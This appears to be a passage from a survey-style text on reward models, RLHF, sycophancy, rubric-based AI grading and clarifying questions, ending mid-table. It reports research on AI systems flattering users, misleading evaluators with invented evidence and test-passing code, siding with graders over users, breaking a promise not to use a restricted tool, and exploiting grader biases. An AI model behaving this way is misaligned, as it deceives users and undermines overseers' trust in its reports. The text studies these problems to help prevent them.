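The number of comparisons limits how much training can improve a policy. A set of M comparisons covers at most 2M different responses and provides no information about the others, so the expected quality of any other response is the average. Only a fraction p of responses suit any given request. However the developer trains the policy, it cannot do better than pick the best of the roughly 2pM suitable responses in the comparisons, which limits the gain to σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

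Aouad and colleagues also show that a developer can get close to this ceiling. The developer takes √(2M) responses and compares every pair once, which uses at most M comparisons and gives a complete ranking. This leaves √(2M) responses to choose from instead of 2M, but taking a square root only halves a logarithm, so for large datasets the gain is smaller than the ceiling by a factor of at most about √2. If people make random mistakes, the developer can rank the responses by how many comparisons they win, and the same guarantee holds for large datasets.

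A 70-billion-parameter reward model stood in for people. The researchers trained reward models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of its choices. They tested each model on 128 new requests, with 8,192 responses per request, and recorded the highest average gold score that best-of-n sampling reached at any n. For the smallest reward model, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in that peak, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. Log M explained 99.0%, so those results alone don't establish the exact shape. For the two larger reward models, √log M fitted significantly better when the choices were error-free. It also fitted well, though less closely, after the researchers added noise that reversed about a third of the choices.

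Data therefore has steeply diminishing returns. If data is the limiting factor and a developer goes from 300,000 comparisons to 30 million, the natural logarithm rises from 12.6 to 17.2. Since √(17.2/12.6) is 1.17, a hundred times as much data raises the attainable gain by only about 17%.

That percentage comes from applying the law exactly as stated, with no added constant, and treating every compared response as relevant to every request. If only one in a thousand were relevant, the same step would raise the gain by 34%. The curves fitted to the experiment also include a constant, which changes the percentages. On those curves, the 29.7 million extra comparisons would add about 59% as much as the researchers gained by going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons.

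Nobody has yet tested the law with human choices or by training a policy. The researchers selected or reweighted responses from a fixed model and treated the large reward model's scores as correct by definition. The experiment therefore measures how closely another reward model can match the large one, but not whether the large model's scores are right.

### Length, confidence and agreement

People preferred the summaries from the model that Stiennon and colleagues trained on human comparisons partly because they were longer. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023) found a much stronger effect of length in the three settings they studied, where most of the increase in reward during training came from longer responses. When they replaced the reward model with a reward for length alone, they reproduced most of RLHF's improvement over the supervised model. They tried several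 ways of keeping responses short, but none worked equally well in every setting.

A longer answer can be better. Including the mileage and service history makes a car advertisement longer, but buyers want that information. Length becomes a problem when training still rewards the policy for adding words after it has nothing useful left to add.

Sounding confident can also win approval. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) examined human preference data used in training and found that people were biased against text that expressed uncertainty. Written instructions to raters can have the opposite effect, as InstructGPT's hedging suggests.

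The third preference, for agreement, leads to sycophancy, in which a model tells users what pleases them rather than what is true or useful. If the owner writes "I think $8,000 is a fair price for my car, don't you?", a sycophantic assistant says yes even if the price is too high for the car to sell. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* that people were more likely to prefer a response when it matched the user's stated views. Both people and reward models sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one.

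A slight bias among raters can become a strong bias in the policy. Suppose two replies are equally useful, but raters choose the flattering one 55% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that preference corresponds to a reward gap of 0.2. If the starting model is equally likely to give either reply, the best policy with a KL penalty of β = 0.05 gives the flattering one 98% of the time. Collecting more comparisons would make the 55% estimate more precise but wouldn't remove the bias.

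### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known example is an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, which OpenAI released over April 24 and 25, 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday, April 27, the company could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

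In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback. In a later, more detailed account, it said the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that users' ratings probably amplified the shift because they can favour agreeable answers. The company called this an early assessment and published no experiment that removed the changes one at a time, so how much each contributed remains unknown.

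Before release, OpenAI's automated evaluations of the update generally looked good, and users seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares their reactions with those of other users. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because users had liked it, and later described that decision as "the wrong call". The A/B test relied on ratings, preferences and usage, so, much like the training reward, it could not detect that the model was too eager to please users.

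### What sycophancy does to the people who like it

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reviews several controlled experiments on how sycophancy affects users. In one, people who talked with an agreeable model became more extreme and more certain in their attitudes, and rated themselves as more intelligent and empathetic. Participants also rated the sycophantic responses as higher in quality and were more willing to use them again. In another experiment, on personal conflicts, sycophantic responses made participants less willing to repair the relationship and more convinced that they were right, but participants trusted the sycophantic models more. A company that trains models on ratings or repeat use would therefore reward the behaviour that caused these harms.

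The same review cites a study that found sycophantic behaviour in 58.2% of cases on medical and mathematical questions, but in only 14.7% of cases did models abandon a correct answer for a wrong one after the user disagreed. Reported rates depend heavily on what researchers count as sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) lists four meanings in use, from agreeing with false claims to failing to question how a user describes a situation.

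That paper separates agreement from friendliness, which many comparisons mix together. It gave a sycophantic and a neutral assistant identical instructions on tone and style, so that they differed only in how they responded to participants' views. The sycophantic assistant made dealing with other people feel harder and less satisfying over time. Warmth may also cause problems. *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) cites work in which models tuned to be warm and empathetic became more sycophantic and less reliable.

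In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) found that sycophantic advice brought people who leaned in opposite directions closer together, contrary to the common fear that it pushes people further in the direction they already lean. The experiment covered 30 decision settings and 1,500 participants. Conlon and Schwardmann think participants extracted useful information from the advice and allowed for its usual degree of flattery, although they still reacted when a particular piece of advice was more or less flattering than that.

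These findings conflict less than they seem to. When someone asks which of two investments to choose, even flattering advice can contain facts that both an optimist and a pessimist lack. When someone describes a quarrel with a sister, the assistant has heard only one side and has little to add except approval. It is harder to reconcile the findings on whether people notice sycophancy. *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* cites evidence that users are unlikely to notice it, whereas Conlon and Schwardmann's participants seem to have discounted it on average. Both could be true if people are generally suspicious of flattery but can't tell which answers contain it. Being able to tell which answers are flattering matters more for training, because a rater judges one answer at a time.

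### Models that learn to mislead their evaluators

An evaluator can also approve a wrong answer because its error is hard to spot. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether ordinary RLHF teaches models to produce such answers without anyone intending it. They gave people a few minutes to judge whether a model's answers to programming problems and questions about long texts were correct. The researchers knew the right answers.

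RLHF made the models better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. Evaluators accepted wrong answers as correct more often, by 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programs. On the reading questions, the models defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence and subtle errors of logic. On the programming problems, they wrote code that was harder to read and could pass the few tests an evaluator had time to write while failing on other inputs.

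The models were small by current standards and the evaluators were short of time, so the percentages may not carry over to other settings. But the same incentive exists wherever an evaluator cannot tell a correct answer from a persuasive one, because training then rewards both equally and the model will produce whichever is easier to write.

### Siding with the grader

A model can please raters without having any concept of them, because training has strengthened whatever habits they liked. A capable model may also form beliefs about how it is scored and act on those beliefs, which researchers call reward-seeking. The two kinds of model look the same as long as the grader rewards what the user wants, but they behave differently when the reward-seeking model believes the grader rewards something else.

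Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, set up that conflict deliberately. The team, from OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research, fine-tuned a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, written as though some claim were true. In one version, the automated grader used in training prefers one way of building a list in Python, called a comprehension, while users prefer another, called a for-loop. A second copy of the model learned the reverse. The measure of reward-seeking is the difference between the two copies:

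gap = share of comprehensions when the grader prefers them − share of comprehensions when users prefer them

A model that served only users would use fewer comprehensions in the first copy than in the second, so its gap would be negative. A model that followed the grader would have a large positive gap.

It matters that the grader and the user have opposing preferences, because a model taught only one party's preference may infer that the other party shares it. In early trials, the researchers taught a model only one party's preference. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that European law favoured comprehensions, reasoned that the leadership must support the law, and started using comprehensions. Stating the preferences in the prompt doesn't work well either, because models may recognise that they are being tested. One model concluded that it should choose what users wanted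 because graders would reward that.

The team applied the method to checkpoints, or saved copies, from different stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 model. The run focused on capabilities and included no safety training. As training went on, the models increasingly sided with the grader on coding style, while their preferences among the other parties changed comparatively little.

Another experiment tested the model's honesty by having it promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, which it then found it needed to finish the task. A late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task, and 9% when they described one that rewarded honesty. In each case, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as wanting the opposite. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking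 via Contrastive Belief Updates*, reports that the late checkpoint's rate was also close to 87% before it had seen any documents. This means that its willingness to keep the promise depended on believing that the grader would reward honesty, not that the documents made an honest model lie.

To check the measure, the researchers trained three models to please a known party. On short programming tasks, the gap identified the right party each time. They also tested a model that another group had trained to cheat on its tests. Its average gap in the grader's favour was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. The gap changed much less for a second cheating model, which fits its makers' view that it had learned to cheat less thoroughly.

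These results come from unfinished models on coding tasks, and they do not show that commercial assistants put graders ahead of users. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) used the same approach to look for the effect in Olmo 3, an open model with public checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, and did not find it. This was one person's project for a training course, but it suggests that such training does not always produce reward-seeking.

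Both theory and experiments can help explain why reward-seeking appears in some training runs and not others. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues introduce a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The framework covers traits in general, and the paper does not test whether models side with the grader. *Physics of RL*, a post based on a simplified mathematical model, hypothesizes that more varied reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

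Training on varied tasks might encourage a model to work out what the grader wants. Suppose 1,000 training steps are spread evenly over ten kinds of task. A habit that helps with only one kind gets 100 steps of reinforcement, while working out what the grader wants can help in all 1,000. This is awkward for developers, because they usually correct a learned proxy by training the model on more varied examples.

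### What each remedy fixes

Developers most often limit the KL divergence, but in experiments by Gao and colleagues, a KL penalty worked like stopping training early. It kept the policy from going as far past the peak but did not raise the gold score at any given divergence. The team warned that this result might depend on their settings. Outside an experiment, there is no gold score to show when to stop, so developers have to collect new human judgments during training. As a rough guide, the law that Aouad and colleagues derived justifies raising the limit by about 4.6 units when the number of comparisons increases a hundredfold. A KL limit does much less to prevent sycophancy, because agreeable replies are already common in the starting model and the policy can shift towards them without moving far.

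Another approach is to train several reward models and give a response a high reward only when they agree that it is good. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste et al., 2024) repeated the Gao experiment with ensembles and optimised cautiously, for example by using the lowest score. This almost eliminated overoptimisation in best-of-n sampling and, combined with a small KL penalty, prevented it in reinforcement learning, even when a quarter of the labels were wrong. However, *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein et al., 2023) found that reward models trained on the same data often share errors, which a policy can still exploit. For example, if every rater prefers long answers, every model in the ensemble will learn to score them highly.

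More data has the best theoretical support of these remedies, though its returns diminish logarithmically. The choice of responses that people compare also matters. The Pong agents that stopped improving when all their feedback came at the start needed judgments of their new behavior, and more judgments of their early play would have helped little.

When raters' judgments are biased, the comparisons themselves have to improve. Stiennon and colleagues improved theirs by training and checking their labelers closely. Developers can also instruct raters to ignore length or to reward an honest "I don't know", give them more time, or choose people who know the subject. None of this helps with an error that even a careful expert would miss. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy before release and would block a launch over a model's behaviour even when users liked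 the model. Such tests can keep a sycophantic model from reaching the public, but they don't change the reward that produced it.

No one has demonstrated a way to eliminate reward-seeking. Penalising bad behaviour may only teach a model more about what graders penalise. Højmark and colleagues cite earlier research in which alignment training carried over less well to new situations when the model was more aware of its graders. They recommend testing checkpoints for reward-seeking during training, while developers can still change what the model learns.

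## Written criteria and AI graders

In RLHF, the reward model has to infer people's reasons from their choices. People can instead write their reasons down as criteria and have a language model, known as an AI grader, check each response against them. People can read and correct these criteria directly, unlike the billions of numbers inside a reward model. The criteria are still a proxy for what people want, and a policy can learn to satisfy them without giving better answers.

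### From general principles to a rubric

Some criteria apply to every request, such as those in Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec, which describe how each company wants its models to behave. Developers can use such principles to guide AI feedback, in which a model criticises responses or chooses between them, as Anthropic did in *Constitutional AI*.

General principles leave much of the interpretation to the grader. A principle of honesty covers the car advertisement, but the grader has to work out that honesty here means mentioning the clutch. A rubric settles such points in advance by listing weighted criteria for a particular request. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* compares a constitution to a prior in statistics, which here means an expectation about which qualities matter before anyone has seen the request. It compares a rubric to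 the same expectation updated for the request.

A good rubric includes requirements the user didn't state. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a walking tour for elderly people, which needs rest breaks and accessible routes. A rubric can also include specialist knowledge. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) has one for a question about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient whose blood is dangerously acidic. It awards 5 points for applying the standard formula to get 780 units, 5 for recommending only about 150 units in the first four hours, and 4 for explaining that correcting the acidity too fast is risky. A response that only applied the formula would lose most of the points.

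### How marks become a reward

Once somebody has written the rubric, the policy writes several responses to the request, 16 in the experiments by Gunjal and colleagues. The AI grader reads each response alongside the rubric and marks every criterion as met or not met. A formula then combines the marks:

reward = (weights of wanted features present + weights of faults avoided) / (total of all weights, ignoring minus signs)

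In symbols, with w for a criterion's weight and g equal to 1 if the grader finds that the criterion holds and 0 if not:

R = [ Σ₊ w·g + Σ₋ |w|·(1 − g) ] / Σ |w|

The first sum runs over criteria with positive weights and the second over those with negative weights. A rubric for the car advertisement might be:

- +5: gives the mileage
- +3: describes the service history
- −4: claims that the clutch is in good condition

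An advertisement that gives the mileage, omits the service history and makes no false claim about the clutch scores (5 + 0 + 4)/12 = 0.75. With a false claim about the clutch, it would score 5/12, or 0.42. A blank page would score 4/12, or 0.33, because it makes no false claim about the clutch.

HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, instead subtracts points for faults and divides by the positive points only, so the same three advertisements would score 0.63, 0.13 and 0. Both formulas rank responses to the same request in the same order. The choice of formula doesn't affect GRPO in its usual form, which measures each reward against the average and spread of its group.

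The simplest rubric has one criterion with a weight of 1, such as whether the answer to a maths problem matches the known answer. Rubrics with more criteria extend this kind of training to tasks where quality has several parts.

The grader can also read the whole rubric and give a single mark out of ten. Gunjal and colleagues found that this worked best overall, though a weighted sum is easier to inspect. Models trained this way scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench, in relative terms, than models trained on marks given without a rubric. Using one generic rubric for every request worked less well than writing a rubric for each. The exact weights seemed to matter less than how much the rubric covered. In one test, removing the labels that ranked criteria by importance raised the HealthBench score slightly, from 37.2% to 38.8%, while keeping only the essential criteria lowered it to 34.9%.

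A weighted sum also lets small merits make up for a fatal fault. Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward*, avoided this when they trained a model at Ant Group to build web apps. An app with an invalid format or broken source code earned 0, and one that would fail when run earned 0.1. Only an app that passed those checks could earn more than 0.2, and its score depended on how well it met a rubric that drew on human expertise. The grader also identified the code likely to have caused each failure, and training penalised that code more heavily when the app scored below its group's average. The model's pass rate on the MiniAppBench benchmark rose from 26.85% to 41.25% over this stage of training.

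### Criteria written by people and by models

Experts' time is expensive, so developers often have a model write the rubrics. Zhang and colleagues measured how much worse these rubrics work than ones written by experts. They took 1,147 pairs of responses with known human preferences, and experts wrote a rubric for each request without seeing the responses. Seven AI models then judged the pairs with no rubric, with a rubric they had written themselves, and with the experts' rubric.

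Models were 22 to 28 percentage points more accurate with the experts' rubrics than with their own. Gemini 3 Pro chose correctly 57% of the time with no rubric, 60% with its own and 83% with the experts'. The researchers deliberately kept hard pairs, such as ones where the worse response was much longer, so the gap may be smaller on ordinary requests. More computing did not close the gap. When GPT-4o-mini sampled 32 rubrics instead of 4, its accuracy fell slightly, from 48.0% to 46.8%.

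Model-generated rubrics contained between 26% and 54% of the experts' criteria, depending on the method, and more than half of the generated criteria matched nothing the experts had written. In one case, a user asked what the savings would be on "120000 for 30 year" and gave no interest rate. The experts' rubric required the response to ask for it. Using the model's rubric, which covered the arithmetic instead, the grader preferred a response that assumed 3% to one that asked.

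Generated rubrics look better when they are judged by how well a policy performs after training on them. Gunjal and colleagues trained policies on three kinds of rubric and tested the policies on 1,000 HealthBench conversations. Policies trained on physicians' rubrics scored 34.8%. Those trained on generated rubrics scored 35.9% when the model writing the rubrics could see a good reference answer, and 32.0% when it could not. The models in the RubricBench test saw only the request, with no reference answer that could supply the expert knowledge they lacked, which may explain much of the difference between the two studies.

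*RubricRAG* (2026) found that generated rubrics missed the detailed clinical criteria in human-written ones. Showing the model human-written rubrics for similar requests brought its rubrics closer to the human ones than fine-tuning did. In *Rubricon*, Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026) instead refined generated rubrics by checking how often sample responses met each criterion. Scores from the refined rubrics agreed with scores from experts' rubrics 9% better than scores from the best rival generator did, and training on the refined rubrics gave 4.5% better performance on HealthBench.

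Generated rubrics can also fail when the honest answer is that the evidence doesn't settle the question. In *ImpossibleRubrics*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models to write rubrics for such questions, each of which came with a fixed set of documents. Another model then wrote answers designed to score as highly as possible, honest or not. A dishonest answer scored at least as well as an honest one on 8% to 26% of 150 tasks, depending on which model had written the rubric.

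One question required an exact probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes. The documents reported no trials on preventing infection, and the generated rubric treated this as a probability of zero. An answer of "0.0%" scored 100 out of 100, while an honest answer saying the documents didn't support any such figure scored 36.

The measured rates depend heavily on how researchers check for dishonesty. On 45 of the harder tasks, Qin and colleagues kept the rubrics, answers and scores the same and changed only the setup of the checking model. The rate was 33%, 76% or 67%, depending on the setup.

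### Graders that misapply a good rubric

Even with experts' rubrics, the best graders in RubricBench were right only about 85% of the time. Some of the remaining cases are probably matters of taste, but others were mistakes. In one case, the rubric required a complete replacement for a piece of code. The grader noted that one response didn't provide it, but chose that response anyway for its better explanation.

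AI graders are also biased, for example toward long answers, flattery and self-praise. To observe a policy discovering such a bias, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted biases in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. One grader scored each response normally. Another added a bonus of 0.5 whenever the response had a chosen feature, which was either particular words, a blessing, self-praise or a fixed format.

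The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight training runs. On instruction-following tasks, it began doing so at about step 116 when the bonus was for particular words, but only at step 478 when it was for self-praise. Policies exploited a bias sooner when the rewarded feature tended to appear in good responses early in training, probably because training then strengthened the feature and response quality together. A model that scored 42.8% on HealthBench improved to 47.4% with ordinary rubric training, but fell to 36.1% when the grader rewarded self-praise.

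### A policy that learns its grader's mistakes

In ordinary training, nobody knows which biases a grader has or what an unbiased score would be. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) at the data company Scale AI used the judgments of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) as a substitute for an unbiased score. This panel took no part in training. The team trained a 7-billion-parameter model separately on medical and science questions, once per subject with a weak grader (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a strong grader (GPT-OSS-120B). The weak grader agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, and the strong grader on 92% of both.

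Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria for which the policy had newly earned credit, and calculated

exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three panel models reject / weight of all new credits

If a policy gained credit for criteria worth 10 points and every model on the panel rejected the credit for 4 of those points, the rate would be 40%. The measure is cautious because a credit doesn't count as rejected if even one panel model accepts it.

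Under the weak grader, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. By the end of the medical run, the panel disagreed with about two-thirds of the credit the policy was newly earning. The training reward kept rising while the panel's score levelled off. Scores on HealthBench, which the researchers did not use for training, rose from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200 and then fell to 27.7%. The medical exploitation rate also rose by about 25 points in models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, so the problem was not limited to small models.

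Under the strong grader, the rate stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. The final HealthBench score was 31.6%. Some of the remaining credits may have been correct. On a separate set of responses marked by human experts, the strong grader matched the experts about as well as the panel's members did, so the panel was not always right when it disagreed with the grader.

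Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by type of mistake. In 36% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the grader accepted a response that met only some of them. In 35%, the grader gave credit for something the response implied but never stated, and in 29% it accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic. The weak grader made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but the three types occurred in nearly the same proportions.

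Running a panel of three leading models on every criterion is expensive, so the researchers looked for a cheaper warning sign. They had the policy write responses while it could see the rubric, then compared how likely it was to write the same words with and without the rubric. The two probabilities grew closer as the policy learned to do what the rubric required. Under the weak grader, they stopped converging or moved apart again within 100 steps of the panel's score peaking, while the training reward showed no such warning sign.

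### Faults the rubric does not mention

A grader can apply a rubric correctly and still reward a worse answer if the rubric leaves out something important. To separate this problem from grader error, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel of three models compare answers from the medical model trained with the strong grader with the original model's answers, once with the rubric and once without. The panel chose the trained model's answers on 86% of prompts when it had the rubric, but chose the original model's on 78% when it didn't.

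The panel's ratings without the rubric help explain the reversal. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. Its answers had almost tripled in length, from about 2,100 characters to 5,800, and they contained more factual claims and more false ones.

About 90% of the weight in these rubrics rewarded a response for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of presentation. Less than 9% rewarded it for avoiding errors or other faults. This imbalance is understandable, since an expert can list the facts a good answer should contain but not every way an answer might mislead. Under such a rubric, an extra paragraph may earn credit and rarely loses any. During training, the share of criteria the policy met rose from 28% to 43% for including content, but slipped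 from 52% to 50% for avoiding faults.

The researchers repeated the comparison on HealthBench, where 22.5% of the weight is on avoiding faults. Among prompts with a clear winner both with and without the rubric, the panel switched from the trained model to the original on 33%, compared with 70% in the first test. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the trained model had not been trained on HealthBench's rubrics, and no run changed only the balance of criteria.

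The judges without a rubric were also AI models, and their instructions may have favoured the original. They were told to rate a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. That is a sensible rule for medical advice, but doctors or patients might have weighed completeness differently.

### Tested remedies

A stronger grader reduces the first problem but costs more. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) put the cost of their stronger grader at twenty times that of the one they used for training. They tried a cheaper approach of ignoring a random selection of the criteria at each training step. The grader applies the same remaining criteria to all responses to the same request, so the comparison between them stays fair.

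Randomly omitting criteria hardly changes the average direction of training, but it makes the reward for some gains less reliable than for others. Suppose one response leads its group by 4 points on a single criterion, and another leads by 1 point on each of four. If each criterion has an even chance of being left out, both leads average 2 points. The first lead is either 4 or 0, with a standard deviation of 2, while the second usually stays near 2, with a standard deviation of 1. A trick that satisfies one criterion therefore earns a noisier reward than a broad improvement. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not an established mechanism.

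They tested models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on questions from outside the training set, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the stronger grader. For the largest model, dropping about half the criteria raised the average score late in training from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. The peak scores were much closer together, at 31.2% and 31.5% in medicine. Dropout mainly slowed the decline after the peak, and the science score still fell by 16 points. Dropout rates between 30% and 50% worked best in most settings, while a rate of 60% was slightly worse than no dropout in medicine.

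Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If three criteria reward the same habit and each has an independent 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped together only one time in eight. Dropping similar criteria as a block improved scores further. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated good responses from bad ones led to a late medical score of 27.0%, below the 28.2% for ordinary training. The team suspects that the extra weight put more pressure on the criteria the policy was already learning to exploit.

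Dropout cannot add a criterion that nobody wrote. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looks for gaps in the rubric before training begins. One model writes a bad response that meets every criterion, such as an answer that correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places the city in Asia. If another model confirms the flaw, a third revises the rubric to catch it. This repeats for up to seven rounds.

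Graders using the revised rubrics picked the better response 77.1% of the time across nine test sets, compared with 74.0% for the next best method and 70.1% for rubrics generated directly from the request. The attacks had to be actual flawed responses, because accuracy reached only 71.7% when a model just described possible flaws. Policies trained on the revised rubrics did best in 13 of 15 comparisons, including every one that controlled for length or style. This suggests that they weren't winning by padding their answers, although an AI model judged these comparisons too.

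Rubrics fixed before training can still miss tricks that the policy learns later. In *Open Rubric System* (2026), Jia, Yang and colleagues describe a system at Alibaba that writes new criteria for each pair of responses during training, based on how the two differ. The grader compares the responses on each criterion from −2 to +2, then takes a weighted average. If a response is slightly better (+1) on a criterion with weight 3 and much worse (−2) on one with weight 1, it scores (3 − 2)/4 = 0.25. Simple programs separately check things like word counts.

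Jia and colleagues report that policies improved more with this system than with a conventional reward model. That comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from changing the criteria, because the conventional model used no written criteria. People still control the general guideline from which the system derives its criteria. When the grader makes mistakes in a particular field, an expert can study them and edit the guideline without retraining the grader.

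## Asking the user what they mean

Developers write rubrics and train reward models before they know who will use the system, but an agent working on a task can ask its user directly. Asking is often the easiest way to find out what a request leaves unspecified. However, each question takes some of the user's time, and an agent that asks about everything doesn't save the user any work.

### What a question is worth

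Suppose an agent thinks there is a 30% chance that it has misread a request, and redoing the work would take an hour. If it guesses, it will spend an average of 0.3 × 60 = 18 minutes on rework. Asking a question that takes five minutes and resolves the ambiguity would save 13 minutes on average. With these times, asking is faster on average whenever the chance of a misreading is above 5/60, or about 8%.

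*Act or Clarify?* (2026) uses a similar calculation to explain when people ask instead of acting. The calculation is based on expected regret, which is how much worse it is, on average, to act now than to act with full knowledge. The 18 minutes above are an example of expected regret.

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, turn the calculation into a rule for language models. The agent gives a probability b(θ) to each thing θ that the user might want, and U(θ, a) measures how well action a would serve a user who wants θ. The value of acting now is that of the action that does best on average:

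V(b) = max over a of Σ b(θ) · U(θ, a)

value of a question = (average of V after each possible answer) − V(b)

The agent asks the question whose value most exceeds the burden of asking it, then uses the answer to update its probabilities. It repeats this until no question is worth asking, and then acts. In the example, V is −18 minutes before the question and 0 after it, so the question's value is 18 minutes.

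Under this rule, a question has no value if no answer would change what the agent does. For example, an agent selling a user's car may have no idea whether the money is for a holiday or a new kitchen, but it shouldn't ask if it would write the same advertisement either way. The size of a possible loss matters as much as its probability. If a misreading would mean selling the car for $700 too little, even a 3% chance of one means an average loss of $21, which justifies a short text message. A rule based only on the agent's confidence would leave out both the effect of the answer and the size of the loss.

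To apply the rule, Dong and colleagues had the model estimate the probabilities, propose multiple-choice or yes-no questions, and predict how the user would answer each. They tested the rule with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choices and online shopping. In 18 of 20 conditions, it matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative, such as asking until the model's confidence passed a threshold.

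The researchers set the penalty for asking a question themselves, but a real agent would have to guess how much an interruption bothers its user. The rule also considers only one question at a time. If an agent needs both the owner's minimum price and the deadline before it can turn down an offer, learning just one may not change its decision, so it may ask for neither.

The agent's probabilities also have to be roughly right. An agent that puts its chance of error at 3% when it is really 30% will expect guessing to waste less than two minutes, so it will guess instead of asking. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for a weaker model deciding when to hand work to a stronger one. The method's success depends on how well the weaker model's confidence matches its results.

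### Assistance games

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had already given a more general reason for machines to ask. They described a game, now usually called an assistance game, in which a person and a machine receive the same reward, based on what the person wants, but only the person knows what that is. The machine therefore has a reason to learn what the person wants by watching, asking, or trying something and seeing the reaction. The person also has a reason to teach it, and neither behaviour has to be programmed separately.

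This differs from having a machine copy what people do. A machine that watches someone drink coffee every morning could learn that coffee is rewarding, but it should then get coffee for that person rather than for itself. People also behave differently when they are teaching. Someone making coffee efficiently won't stop to point out where the spare filters are.

An example in the paper shows why teaching can be worth a small sacrifice. A person makes two office items, and a machine then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Each paperclip is worth θ to the person and each staple 1 − θ. Suppose θ is 0.52, a very slight preference for paperclips. Someone working alone would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. But a machine that sees two paperclips will infer a clear preference and make 90 more, worth 46.8. If the person makes one of each instead, they lose 0.04, but the machine can infer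 that they hardly mind which they get and make 50 of each, worth 50. This only works if the machine interprets the person's choice as a way of teaching it, as well as a way of getting office items.

The game assumes that the person knows what they want, and recent work such as *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) does the same. That assumption fits less well when the person is still undecided, because there is no settled θ for the machine to discover.

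The original game also has only one person. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studied machines that act for several people, who may have reasons to mislead. If a couple owns the car and the agent adds up their wishes, the partner who mildly prefers a quick sale may claim to be desperate for one. Fickinger and colleagues explored how far this temptation shrinks when people must show their preferences through choices that leave them worse off if they exaggerate.

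### Unclear goals and unstated limits

*AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how agents cope when different kinds of information are unclear or missing. It used 48 practical computer tasks, such as setting folder permissions or producing a sales report, with seven versions of each. One version was complete, and the other six left the goal, the context (such as which data source to use) or the constraints (what the agent may open or change) either ambiguous or missing. In a file-counting task, for instance, the ambiguous goal was to produce a suitable summary, and the version with a missing goal named the file but gave no instruction about what to do with it.

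Five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro, attempted every version three times in each of four harnesses, for 20,160 runs. One harness was OpenClaw, the software in the gym-booking case. A run counted as complete if the agent produced the intended result using the required steps, and as compliant if it broke none of the task's rules. The last column gives the estimated number of runs that would have been both complete and compliant if users had answered the agents' questions.

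| Version of the task | Complete | Compliant | Both | Both, with answers (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full information | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
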